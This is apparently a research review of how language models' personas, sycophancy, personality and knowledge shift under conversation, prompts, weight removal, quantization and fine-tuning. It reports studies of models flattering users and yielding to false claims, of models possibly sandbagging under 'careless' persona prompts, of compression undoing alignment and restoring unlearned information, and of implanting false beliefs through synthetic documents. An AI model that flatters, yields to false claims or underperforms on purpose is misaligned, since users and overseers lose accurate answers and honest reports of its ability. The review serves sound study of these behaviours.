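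The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* gives examples from other models after 30 turns of open-ended talk. GPT-5.2 tended to design things, and in one conversation two copies kept revising a "Growth Contract" while asking each other for details that neither had. A reader who tried GPT-4o got increasingly long plans for engaging stakeholders in education. These models kept acting as assistants, even though the other speaker didn't need help.

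In the comments, the post's author tentatively suggests that attractor states resemble a return to base-model behaviour. Early training checkpoints of the Olmo models repeated themselves much as a base model would, and later ones were more coherent. This explanation may apply to verbatim repetition, but it is harder to see how it would account for GPT-4o's stakeholder plans. Some of the reported states may also be accidents. The author had seen only one case of Claude Opus 4.5 claiming to have been human all along, and a reader traced it to a stray "Human:" label in the text.

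Ko and Geiping also measured how far different models pull each other in a debate. They represented a model's last message as a point, and compared where model A ended up when debating model B (m) with where A and B each ended up when debating a copy of themselves (s_A and s_B). The pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

α is 0 if model A ends where it would have ended anyway, and 1 if it moves all the way to model B's usual endpoint. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Chance variation between debates also pushes α above 0, because a model whose debate with its own copy ended unusually far from B will probably end closer to B next time. The difference between the two models is therefore more informative than either value alone.

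Models can also pick up particular habits from their conversation partners without either being instructed to change. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do this more. Models that flattered a lot when talking to copies of themselves tended to make their partners more flattering. Assigned opinions were less predictable. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models moved toward neutral positions whichever side they had to argue, while Grok 4.1 kept strongly to a supportive stance.

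### How the default can be both fragile and a resting point

In Lu and colleagues' conversations, models easily left the default persona, while in those of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, they ended up in it. Both findings can be true, because a model can settle into its default persona when little in its context calls for another character, yet need only a little contrary text to move away from it.

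A toy calculation shows how one rule can produce both results. Let the model's position be a weighted average of everything that influences it, on a scale where the Assistant is at 1 and some other character is at 0. Suppose training pulls toward 1 with a weight of 5, a system prompt for the other character pulls toward 0 with a weight of 20, and each exchange has a weight of 1. Practical exchanges pull toward 1, and emotional or personal ones pull toward 0.

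| Context | Calculation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5/5 | 1.00 |
| 15 emotional exchanges | 5/20 | 0.25 |
| 15 emotional exchanges, then 15 practical ones | 20/35 | 0.57 |
| System prompt for another character | 5/25 | 0.20 |
| The same prompt, then 50 practical exchanges | 55/75 | 0.73 |
| The same prompt, then 50 personal questions | 5/75 | 0.07 |

Training pulls the model toward the Assistant persona, but too weakly to keep it there through 15 emotional exchanges. The model still returns most of the way to that persona once enough practical requests outweigh the system prompt. In this sense, drift both accumulates and depends on context, because it builds up through the text added to the context.

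The rule is too simple in at least two ways. It gives every exchange equal weight, although Lu and colleagues' regression suggests that the latest message matters most. It also predicts, in the last row, that personal questions strengthen an assigned character, but the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' study faded even in interviews. A better rule would give the system prompt less weight as the context grows. To estimate how much less, researchers could give the same model identical interviews and practical tasks, with and without an assigned character, and compare its answers with those it gives after filler of several lengths.

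## Giving way to the user as a form of learning from context

A model is often right to change its answer in response to the conversation, such as when a search tool returns a corrected date or a user points out a slip in a calculation. In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues argued that factual sycophancy is largely this same process, which they call in-context updating, but with too much weight given to what the user says.

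The usual explanation is that models give way because training has taught them to seek approval. Another is that they treat the user's claim as evidence. The difference matters for the fragility hypothesis, because the first explanation implies that a few words of pressure can override a model's honesty, while under the second the model may still be honest but judge the evidence poorly.

### Changing who makes the claim

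Shapira and colleagues tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna). They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own, added one sentence supporting a wrong option, and varied the source of that claim. The user might say "I believe the answer is C" or mention that a friend had picked C. Other versions attributed the claim to a professor, a standard textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool the model had called.

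Mistakes in credible outside sources, such as a textbook, changed the models' answers far more often than the user's own opinion did. If models gave way only to please the user, these mistakes should have had little effect. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user backed one wrong option and a credible source backed another, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. The lookup tool changed answers especially often, but most models changed their answers nearly as often when the user merely reported what the tool had returned.

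Arguments have a similar effect. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a wrong suggestion cut performance by 34% when it came with a justification written by another model, and by 11% and 7% when it was presented in two other ways.

In one of Shapira and colleagues' comparisons, an unsupported claim swayed models more often when it came from the user than from a friend or another person with no stated expertise. This favours the older explanation, because the claim's value as evidence doesn't account for the difference unless models treat users as better informed than their friends.

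The user is also the audience, so a model might repeat the user's mistake out of politeness. To test this, the researchers told models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models used what they were told about the audience in a side task where the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response, so they had not ignored it.

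However, both versions also told the model that its score depended only on correctness, so it had no stated reason to please anyone. A model that learned to agree in training could also keep agreeing without an audience, since such training doesn't necessarily teach it to check who is reading.

### Firm models and yielding models

In another comparison, the model had first answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those the added claim gave the correct answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 98% of the time. Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time, respectively.

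Half of the suggestions were right, so even if Opus 5 rejected every false claim from a credible source, it accepted at most 54% of the true ones. By the same arithmetic, Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the false claims from credible sources. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus 5 seem to have a much firmer character, because it would miss the true claims that Opus 5 rejected.

The link also appeared within individual models. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made models less willing to follow credible sources. Across these prompts, the drop in deference to the user and the drop in following credible sources correlated at 0.87 in the four commercial models. The correlation was 0.90 in two small open models, which the researchers also steered. This is better evidence than the contrast between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because comparing a model with itself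 largely removes differences in how confident models are in their answers.

### How far a claim should move a model

Li and colleagues' definition of sycophancy allows a model to change its answer in response to new evidence, but applying the definition requires a standard for how large a change the evidence justifies. Bayes' rule, which specifies how new evidence should change a probability, provides one for simple cases.

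Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model is 80% confident in A. Somebody then says that the answer is B. Assume that the model's confidence is accurate, that the speaker names the right option with probability r whichever option it is, and that the speaker's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Then

odds of A after the claim = (0.8/0.2) × (1 − r)/r.

| Speaker's reliability (r) | Confidence in A afterwards | Better answer |
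|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | 80% | A |
| 60% | 73% | A |
| 80% | 50% | Either |
| 90% | 31% | B |

A user's guess should not change the model's confidence. If users who offer an unsupported answer are right 60% of the time, their claim should lower the model's confidence by 7 points but leave its answer unchanged. If the source is right 90% of the time, the model should switch to B. It should still switch, with 66% confidence, when there are four options and both the model's doubt and the source's errors are spread evenly among the alternatives.

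By this standard, Sonnet 5 may have been right to follow credible sources even when they were wrong, since a model isn't given the correct answers. Its readiness to follow users is harder to defend. Opus 5's 27% makes sense only if it had more confidence in its own answers than in the sources, and its answers were wrong on half of the questions.

Bayes' rule also suggests that repeated pushback might work partly because the model treats repetition as new evidence. When the same user says B again without adding anything, there is no new evidence. A model that treated each repetition as the statement of a new, independent witness with 60% reliability would multiply the odds of A by two thirds each time. Starting from odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A, it would switch to B at the fourth assertion.

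Real models depart from Bayes' rule even when no user is involved. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then gave them advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The models gave advice that contradicted them far more weight, relative to advice that agreed, than Bayes' rule justifies.

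The models were also more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it. They changed it in only 13.1% of cases when it was visible, compared with 32.5% when the researchers hid it. The models are now old, but the result shows that models can respond too strongly to contradiction even when there is no user to please.

### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

Two behaviours can be correlated without sharing a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues therefore identified the weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, removed them, and checked whether the models also became worse at accepting corrections.

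For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it gave up a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. To represent behaviour they wanted to keep, they used a second set of 512 ordinary instructions and factual questions without any user opinion. Neither set included claims from outside sources.

The method uses the loss of a response y to a prompt x, ℓ = −log P(y | x), which rises as the response becomes less probable. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by approximately

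Δ = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as w increases. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight line between w and zero. For example, if w is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, Δ is 0.1, and removing the weight should multiply the probability of the response by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90.

Each weight received two scores:

- The removal score is the average of Δ over the sycophantic examples. A high score means that removing the weight should make those responses less likely.
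- The protection score is the average of |Δ| over the behaviour to keep. Without the absolute value, a weight that raised the loss on one answer and lowered it equally on another would score zero, although removing it would disturb both.

The researchers excluded from removal the 0.005% of weights with the highest protection scores in each block of the network. They ranked the rest of each block by removal score and set the 1,000 highest-ranked weights across the model, about one in ten million, to zero. As a control, they removed 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same blocks. Scoring weights one at a time is an approximation that can miss weights that matter only in combination, but the results below come from actually removing the weights.

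| Test | Llama: original | Targeted removal | Random removal | Qwen: original | Targeted removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way on new questions | 57.4% | 37.5% | 57.4% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.8% |
| Gave way when the user challenged its answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 84.7% | 38.1% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 57.0% | 57.7% | 57.1% | 67.9% | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 62.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% | 39.6% | 40.2% | 40.0% |
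| HumanEval+ (writing code) | 64.0% | 64.6% | 61.6% | 40.9% | 37.2% | 41.5% |

Targeted removal cut sycophancy substantially without eliminating it. Most general scores hardly changed, though Qwen lost nearly 4 points on MMLU and on coding.

The removal also weakened useful correction. When Llama's first answer was wrong, a reliable source giving the right answer originally raised that answer's log-odds by 6.14, multiplying the odds by about 460. After the removal, the increase was 2.86, a factor of about 17. This 53% drop in the log-odds increase was larger than the 35% reduction in Llama's movement toward users' false claims. The trade-off was better in Qwen, where useful correction fell by 25% and movement toward false claims fell by 42%.

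Given a few labelled examples in the prompt, the models sorted reviews and news articles under made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar" about as well as before. The removal therefore seems to have affected how they respond to claims about an answer, but not how they use context in general.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights selected, 30% in Qwen and 39% in Llama had also been selected for sycophancy. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples reproduced 70% of the original weights in Qwen and 85% in Llama, so the overlap was a little under half of what would be expected if the two behaviours used the same weights. Weights selected for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy set by 1% or less. Deferring to users and learning from sources therefore rely on some of the same weights, but other weights may be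 specific to deferring to users.

In its original responses, Llama also gave claims the wrong weight. A false claim raised the log-odds of the wrong option by 5.59 when the user made it and by 6.49 when a reliable source did. In the two-option example, a user with 60% reliability should cause less than a fifth of the shift that a 90%-reliable source causes. Some of this model's apparent weakness of character is therefore a useful ability to accept information, which it applies almost equally to good and poor evidence.

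The researchers searched for weights that support sycophancy while protecting those that support factual answers, and they did not try the reverse, so the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy is easier to disturb than knowledge. Removing weights at random, which targeted neither, had little effect on either.

### Resisting pressure and accepting correction

If giving way to users and learning from context rely on the same mechanism, training a model to resist users could also make it less responsive to good evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four small open models. After a model's first answer, a user either insisted on a wrong answer without evidence or supplied a reference note that supported the correct one.

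Training Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under pressure reduced unsupported yielding by 32.9 percentage points on a fact-checking dataset, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a note fell by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure people and works, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised correction by 9.6 points.

Training on pressure and evidence together improved both behaviours on three of four datasets in Llama-3.1-8B, but on only one in Qwen3-8B, which already resisted pressure well. Developers can therefore sometimes avoid the trade-off by including examples where the model should change its answer.

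Ma and colleagues also found that, on one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding were among the top 50 for useful updating. This overlap may overstate how much the two have in common, because the researchers selected both groups by comparing activations with and without a follow-up message. A neuron that responds to any follow-up could appear in both.

The trade-off may also be milder when the model knows the answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues used steering to change agreement with false claims while hardly affecting agreement with true ones, but they tested mostly simple questions. A model that can answer such questions can check the user's claim against its own answer. If it doesn't know the answer, it has to judge the source, and learning to distrust unsupported claims may then make it distrust correct ones.

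Current models can hold firm when a user is wrong. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which tests tutoring in structural engineering, a student insists that correct work is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon upheld the work in 98.5% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 46.5%. Some of GLM's failures were on problems it couldn't solve, but it also gave way on half of the problems it could solve. A high score on this test could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness, and telling them apart would require a comparison with cases where the student's objection is right.

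### The case for approval-seeking

A user who says "I'd be pleased if you said B" has given no evidence for B. In the weight-removal experiment, wishes like this made the original Llama model give way in 57.7% of cases and Qwen in 73.6%, at least as often as stated beliefs did. Defenders of the approval account can reasonably question whether a model that gives way to a wish is learning from evidence.

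A system prompt that told the models to avoid being overly agreeable reduced yielding to users' wishes much more than yielding to users who said they had a reason. In Llama, the first rate fell from 57.7% to 4.3% and the second from 89.7% to 79.2%. In Qwen, the first fell from 73.6% to 41.8% and the second from 72.1% to 70.1%. This suggests two processes, one that accommodates what the user wants and one that responds to apparent evidence. They are not fully separate, because removing the 1,000 weights reduced both kinds of yielding. A model may also read a wish as an instruction to give that answer. The prompt was also a crude remedy, since it lowered Llama's score on TriviaQA from 62.4% to 37.2%.

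Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate the user's influence from the effect of evidence by attributing the same belief first to an unnamed third party and then to the user. They count any extra shift in the model's answers in the second case as sycophancy. They report robust evidence of it in forecasts of conversations, moral judgements and questions of cultural acceptability.

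Ma and colleagues found the reverse for documented evidence. All four models corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same reference note as a personal opinion. If the models were seeking approval, the user's version should have been more persuasive. Perhaps attributing a bare opinion to the user makes it more persuasive, while "I think" makes a documented fact sound less certain.

Defenders also argue that the model detects the user's error but agrees anyway. Pandey (2026) reaches this conclusion in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, which studied attention heads in twelve open models. These heads are the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. Many of the heads that mattered most for recognizing an isolated false statement also mattered most when a user asserted one. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%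 but left accuracy in judging statements at about 70%.

This finding is also compatible with updating. A person who defers to a textbook may still remember having thought otherwise, and a model's internal signal that a claim is false could likewise remain after stronger evidence has outweighed it. It would be more decisive to test whether the same signal appears when a model accepts a textbook's wrong answer.

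Pandey also compared two versions of Llama 70B that Meta built from the same pretrained weights. Sycophancy fell from 39% in version 3.1 to 3.5% in version 3.3, while the overlap between the two groups of heads changed little. Post-training can evidently greatly change how a model acts on this signal without removing the signal.

The two explanations can both be true. In a separate study of preference training, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, which could teach a model to give too much weight to what users say. But a model can also learn this without any reward for pleasing people. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training on arithmetic problems in which the user's proposed answer is always right and the model confirms it. After this training, the model also confirms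 wrong answers, as it might if it had learned that users are reliable.

### Flattery and validation

The updating account explains factual sycophancy at most. Shapira and colleagues found that removing the 1,000 weights did not also make the models' feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems less flattering. The average rate of overly positive feedback went from 49.4% to 49.9% in Llama and from 42.2% to 47.9% in Qwen. Excessive validation in answers to personal questions stayed above 90% in both models.

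The result agrees with earlier evidence that models can represent different kinds of sycophancy separately, although some do so more than others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found that Gemma-3-12B represented yielding on facts and yielding on opinions with nearly the same direction, while Llama-3.1-8B used largely distinct ones.

The system prompt against agreeableness did reduce flattering feedback, from 49.4% to 25.3% in Llama and from 42.2% to 29.1% in Qwen. Flattery was therefore more like yielding to a wish than to an argument, which fits the approval account better. But the same prompt did not reduce excessive validation in either model.

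## Knowledge and skills under the same disturbances

Comparing how easily social traits, facts and skills shift would require disturbing one model in one way and measuring all three. No published study seems to have done this. Two studies from 2026 come close. One altered the weights of five models and measured capabilities and personality together, and the other trained models on short emotional reactions and then gave them social and factual tasks.

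A directed change, such as training for warmth or editing a fact, usually affects its target most, so its side effects are better evidence of fragility. Random damage is a fairer test because it favours no trait, but it has to be strong enough to change something. Shapira and colleagues, for example, removed 1,000 random weights from Llama-3.1-8B and found no change in how often it gave way to users, even on a held-out dataset.

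### Reshaping the weights

Each layer of a language model multiplies activations by matrices, which are tables of weights. A matrix stretches activations more in some directions than in others, and the factors by which it does so are its singular values. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed these factors in three Llama and two Qwen models without changing the directions. They replaced each singular value s with

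s′ = G × (s/G)^(1 + α),

where G is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A positive α exaggerates the differences between them, and a negative α evens them out. At α = 0.2, a singular value four times as large as G grows by a factor of 4^0.2, or about 1.32, and one a quarter as large as G shrinks by the same factor. This change isn't random, but it doesn't target any trait either.

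Llama 3.1 8B was the most sensitive of the five models:

| Test | α = −0.2 | α = −0.15 | Original | α = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 16.7% | 32.1% | 44.7% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU) | 35.3% | 41.2% | 49.8% | 47.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 81.5% | 73.1% |
| BBH (mostly reasoning) | 38.6% | 44.2% | 45.1% | 35.2% |
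| GSM8K (arithmetic problems), answered without written reasoning | 24.8% | 55.1% | 32.4% | 15.9% |

Luan and colleagues measured personality with TRAIT, a test of eight traits. Each question has four possible responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The score is the share of probability that the model assigns to the two high-trait responses. The ranking of the traits by score stayed fairly stable in every setting. Agreeableness and conscientiousness remained high, and narcissism and psychopathy remained low, even in the setting where Llama 3.1 8B lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score.

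This result is weaker evidence against the fragility hypothesis than it first appears. Luan and colleagues show the trait scores only in charts and don't report run-to-run variation, so readers can't calculate a fragility for the traits. Traits can also keep their order while their scores change considerably. The profiles did shift, especially in openness, agreeableness, Machiavellianism and neuroticism, and strongly positive values of α tended to lower agreeableness and raise Machiavellianism.

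MMLU-Pro also requires a damaged model to write an answer that a program can extract, whereas TRAIT only compares the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made responses. A model that could no longer write properly might still assign a higher probability to the kind response than to the cruel one. To make the tests comparable, one could score the knowledge questions by answer probabilities too.

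Across 32 altered versions of four models, the estimated change in factual knowledge also had a correlation of 0.53 with the change in agreeableness. This result is only suggestive, because versions of the same model aren't independent, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's manner shifts while its knowledge stays the same.

### Rounding the weights

Many people save memory by running language models in quantized form, with each weight rounded to one of a small number of values. With b bits per weight, there are 2^b possible values. If the weights run from −1 to 1 and the values are evenly spaced, 4 bits allow 16 values and a rounding error of at most 0.067, while 3 bits allow 8 values and an error of at most 0.143. Each bit removed roughly doubles the maximum error.

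Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, gave six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types using four two-way distinctions. Before compression, four of the models came out as ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling and judging), a type associated with warmth and guidance. The other two differed only in favouring thinking over feeling. One method of 4-bit compression changed the type of one model, and another changed the type of two. Heavier 2-bit compression changed only the two models that had favoured thinking, so that all six came out as ENFJ.

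Compression had a clearer effect on how models followed a personality prompt. Fu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer as each of the 16 personality types. The original model's answers matched the requested type 7 times, compared with 8 and 9 times for the 4-bit versions and 5 times for the 2-bit version. Uncompressed models with at least 70 billion parameters came out as ENFJ whatever type the prompt requested, and compression made them more likely to take on the requested type. A compressed model may therefore have the same default personality but be easier to shift from it with a prompt. However, these results are based on self-descriptions, which are a poor guide to behaviour, and Fu and colleagues did not measure accuracy alongside them.

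Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, measured behaviour instead. They asked three small models 12,148 questions about people from different social groups, such as which of two people did something wrong. The text never contains enough information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown", and one of the wrong answers fits a stereotype. Each model answered every question five times at each of five levels of precision. Rath and Maliakkal then took the questions on which the original model never gave the stereotyped answer, and counted how many the compressed model gave that answer to at least once.

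They also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log P over a text's tokens. It rises when a model predicts the text less well.

| Model | New stereotyped answers at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | At 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

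On average, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at full precision to 63.1% at 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression weakens what the models learned in post-training about withholding judgement, so the models revert to stereotypes from pretraining. They also conclude that standard measures of quality don't detect this change.

The figures support this best for Mistral. In the other two models, perplexity rose so steeply at 3 bits that a developer would have noticed the damage. Compression also disrupted stereotyped answers: on questions where a model had always given one, it did so in about 71% of runs at 3 bits. Stereotyped answers still increased overall because the models had given more unbiased answers to begin with.

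A simpler explanation is that random damage flips whichever answers a model gives by a narrow margin. Suppose that a model prefers "unknown" by a margin m in log-odds, and that rounding shifts the margin by random noise with standard deviation σ. The answer flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. If m is twice σ, 2.3% of answers flip. If the noise then doubles, as it roughly does between 4 and 3 bits, 15.9% flip. The measured rises, such as from 3.4% to 21.1% in Phi, are of a similar kind, though real questions have many different margins. Rath and Maliakkal also cite a study of ten models that identified the models' uncertainty as a driver of flipped answers.

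This explanation also applies to facts. A fact that a model recalls by a narrow margin should be as vulnerable as a narrowly held disposition, and a firmly held disposition should survive. Rath and Maliakkal cite evidence that a Llama 2 chat model compressed to 4 bits invented noticeably more false information, in fields including medicine and finance. None of these experiments compared facts and dispositions that started with the same margin, so they can't show that being social makes a trait easier to damage.

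### Training on first-person reactions

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to react to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone with a particular belief about themselves would. They used three pairs of opposite beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, and incapable and capable. The training data had about 343 short replies for each belief and used the same events for all six. After training, the models expressed the trained belief more often on a questionnaire written by clinicians, even in kinds of answer the training hadn't covered, such as how they explained an event or what they would do next. The average increase was between 14 and 24 percentage points for each of the ten models.

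For the behavioural tests, Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B trained three times with different random seeds, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They report each result as the difference between the model with the negative belief and the model with its positive opposite. The ranges here cover all three pairs of beliefs:

| Measure | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stating a need of one's own | −0.6 to −15.3 |
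| Changing an answer after pushback, Llama | +11.3 to +47.1 |
| Changing an answer after pushback, Qwen and Gemma | −0.2 to +1.2 |
| Accuracy on social reasoning | −4.2 to −18.2 |
| Accuracy on factual questions, Llama and Gemma | −2.5 to +2.5 |
| Accuracy on factual questions, Qwen | −1.5 to −5.5 |

Social behaviour and social reasoning moved much more than factual accuracy, as the hypothesis predicts. The factual test had only 200 questions, so a difference of 2.5 points is five questions, and the test could miss a small real effect.

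Sycophancy doesn't fit the pattern well. Training made Llama more likely to change an answer after pushback but hardly affected the other two models. Even in Llama, the difference between the incapable and capable versions was 37, 11 or 47 points on the same data, depending on the random seed. No model changed consistently on a separate test of conformity to a user's wrong answer.

The design also limits what one can conclude about facts and skills. The training was all about the self and social life, so it targeted social traits more than knowledge of geography. Comparing two trained models would also miss any facts that both had forgotten. The only skill tested for accuracy was social reasoning, which overlaps with social disposition. The questions put the model in the situation and asked how people would respond, so a model trained to feel unlovable might choose a gloomier answer without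 having become worse at reasoning. A test on arithmetic or programming would show whether non-social skills held up as well as facts did.

In the same experiment, the training made the incapable version of Qwen3-8B less ready to answer but did not reduce its knowledge. Wu and colleagues gave the models 817 multiple-choice questions, with and without the extra option "I don't know". Without that option, the incapable version was right 62.7% of the time and the capable version 60.6%. When the option was added, the incapable version gave it an average probability of 20.3% on questions that both versions had answered correctly, compared with 3.6% for the capable version.

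### Personality prompts and test scores

A prompt can lower a model's score on a knowledge test without changing any weights. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) asked models to respond in a way that matched a list of adjectives. The list for low conscientiousness included "extremely lazy", "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless". With this list, GPT-4.1, Llama-3-70B and Llama-4 scored 20 to 40 percentage points lower on safety-related tests and substantially lower on MMLU.

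Other personalities affected conduct more than knowledge. Combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism lowered scores on a test of everyday moral judgement by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 points in Llama-3-70B, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points. High extraversion lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points and had little effect on general knowledge. Fitz and colleagues take this as evidence that personality and capability are largely independent.

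But low conscientiousness was also part of the hostile combination, which barely affected MMLU, so the size of the effect on knowledge depends on the wording of the prompt. Perhaps the adjectives about carelessness had less influence when mixed with many others. A model told to be careless also follows the instruction by getting questions wrong, just as a model told to be cruel follows it by making poor moral judgements. Each score fell most clearly when the prompt called for behaviour that would lower it. Fitz and colleagues suggest that the models may be "sandbagging", or performing below their ability.

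Model size may affect skills and social traits differently. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that personas changed reasoning scores most in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and hardly more than chance would in a 14-billion-parameter one. It also describes style in social and communicative tasks as becoming more flexible as models grow. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between a model's size and how strongly an agreeable persona raised its agreement with users. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that as models grow, personas affect their reasoning less, without a similar decline in the effect on their manner.

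Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, built seventeen characters with the same model, tools and memory, varying only the character description. Every character correctly answered the questions that had checkable answers, including one about the Great Wall of China, but their tone, framing and humour differed sharply.

The persona affected how complete an answer was. When asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the persona of an advanced physics student added that the result differs in a computer's floating-point arithmetic. The persona changed the delivery of advice more than its content. A sceptical character and an earnest one both recommended a calm, direct talk with a coworker who took credit for the user's work, but only the sceptic advised gathering evidence first.

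Of the evidence on prompts, this case matches the hypothesis most closely, but it is a case study with 15 prompts. The facts were also easy, so a persona would have had to disrupt the model a great deal before it got them wrong. None of the characters was meant to be ignorant. A character who believed in a flat Earth would presumably have given different answers about geography.

### Facts that training removes or adds

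Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it learned earlier, because the new training changes weights that the old abilities depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and its severity varies. Training for warmth left most models' MMLU scores about the same, while further training on specialised text lowered most of Llama-3-8B's scores. Both also changed the models' manner or self-description. The effect on factual knowledge therefore depends on the data and the amount of training, and nobody seems to have varied these systematically while also measuring a social trait.

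A fact that a model no longer states may still be in its weights. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites an experiment on models that developers had trained to "unlearn" sensitive information. After the models were compressed, up to 83% of that information came back.

Rounding alone could produce this effect. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.45 to 0.42. If compression rounds weights to 16 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, both numbers become 0.467 and the change is lost. The same arithmetic applies to any late training that moves weights only slightly, including training that gives a model its character. The same paper cites evidence that compression can remove safety behaviour while perplexity stays low. In both cases, compression can undo a small, recent change, whether it concerns conduct or facts.

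Researchers can also try to replace one fact with another. Luan and colleagues describe ROME, a method that locates where a model stores an association, usually in the feed-forward part of its middle layers, and then makes a small change to the weights there. A model that answers one question differently after such an edit has not necessarily absorbed the new fact.

Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how deeply models believed implanted facts. They checked whether a model used the fact in related problems, including estimates several logical steps away from it, and whether it stood by the fact when challenged or asked to examine its own answer. They also used simple classifiers to test whether the model's activations represented the fact the same way as genuine knowledge.

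Prompts and direct edits to the weights failed to implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on many documents that treated a fact as true often succeeded, and the resulting beliefs behaved much like genuine knowledge. But implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle, and the models represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

A model's factual beliefs are thus far from fixed, but a new one seems to need support from the rest of what the model knows. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' beliefs about the self spread to many other kinds of answer after a few hundred short replies. It may be easier to change a model's character broadly than to change a factual belief deeply, but a fair comparison would use the same number of examples for each and apply the same tests of depth. Wu and colleagues did not test how their models responded to contrary evidence, and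 a model might drop an implanted belief that it is worthless as soon as somebody challenged it.

### Problems spread over several messages

Conversation disturbs a model's skills as well as its persona. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving tasks. The models scored 39% lower on average when the user revealed the instructions bit by bit than when the user gave them all in a single message, even though the user never argued or expressed emotion.

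Most of the loss was in reliability rather than aptitude. The study defines aptitude as a model's score in its best runs of a task, and unreliability as the gap between its best and worst runs. For example, a hypothetical model might score 90 in its best runs and 70 in its worst when it gets the whole task at once. If its best runs score 80 and its worst score 20 when it gets the task in pieces, it can still do the task nearly as well as before, but does so much less often: its aptitude has dropped by 10 points, while its unreliability has risen from 20 points to 60.

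Models went wrong mainly by guessing at missing details, attempting a full solution too early, and then relying on it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested this on arithmetic problems and found that removing the model's earlier replies from the conversation partly restored performance. In one kind of failure, the model invented a detail early on and carried it through to a wrong final answer.

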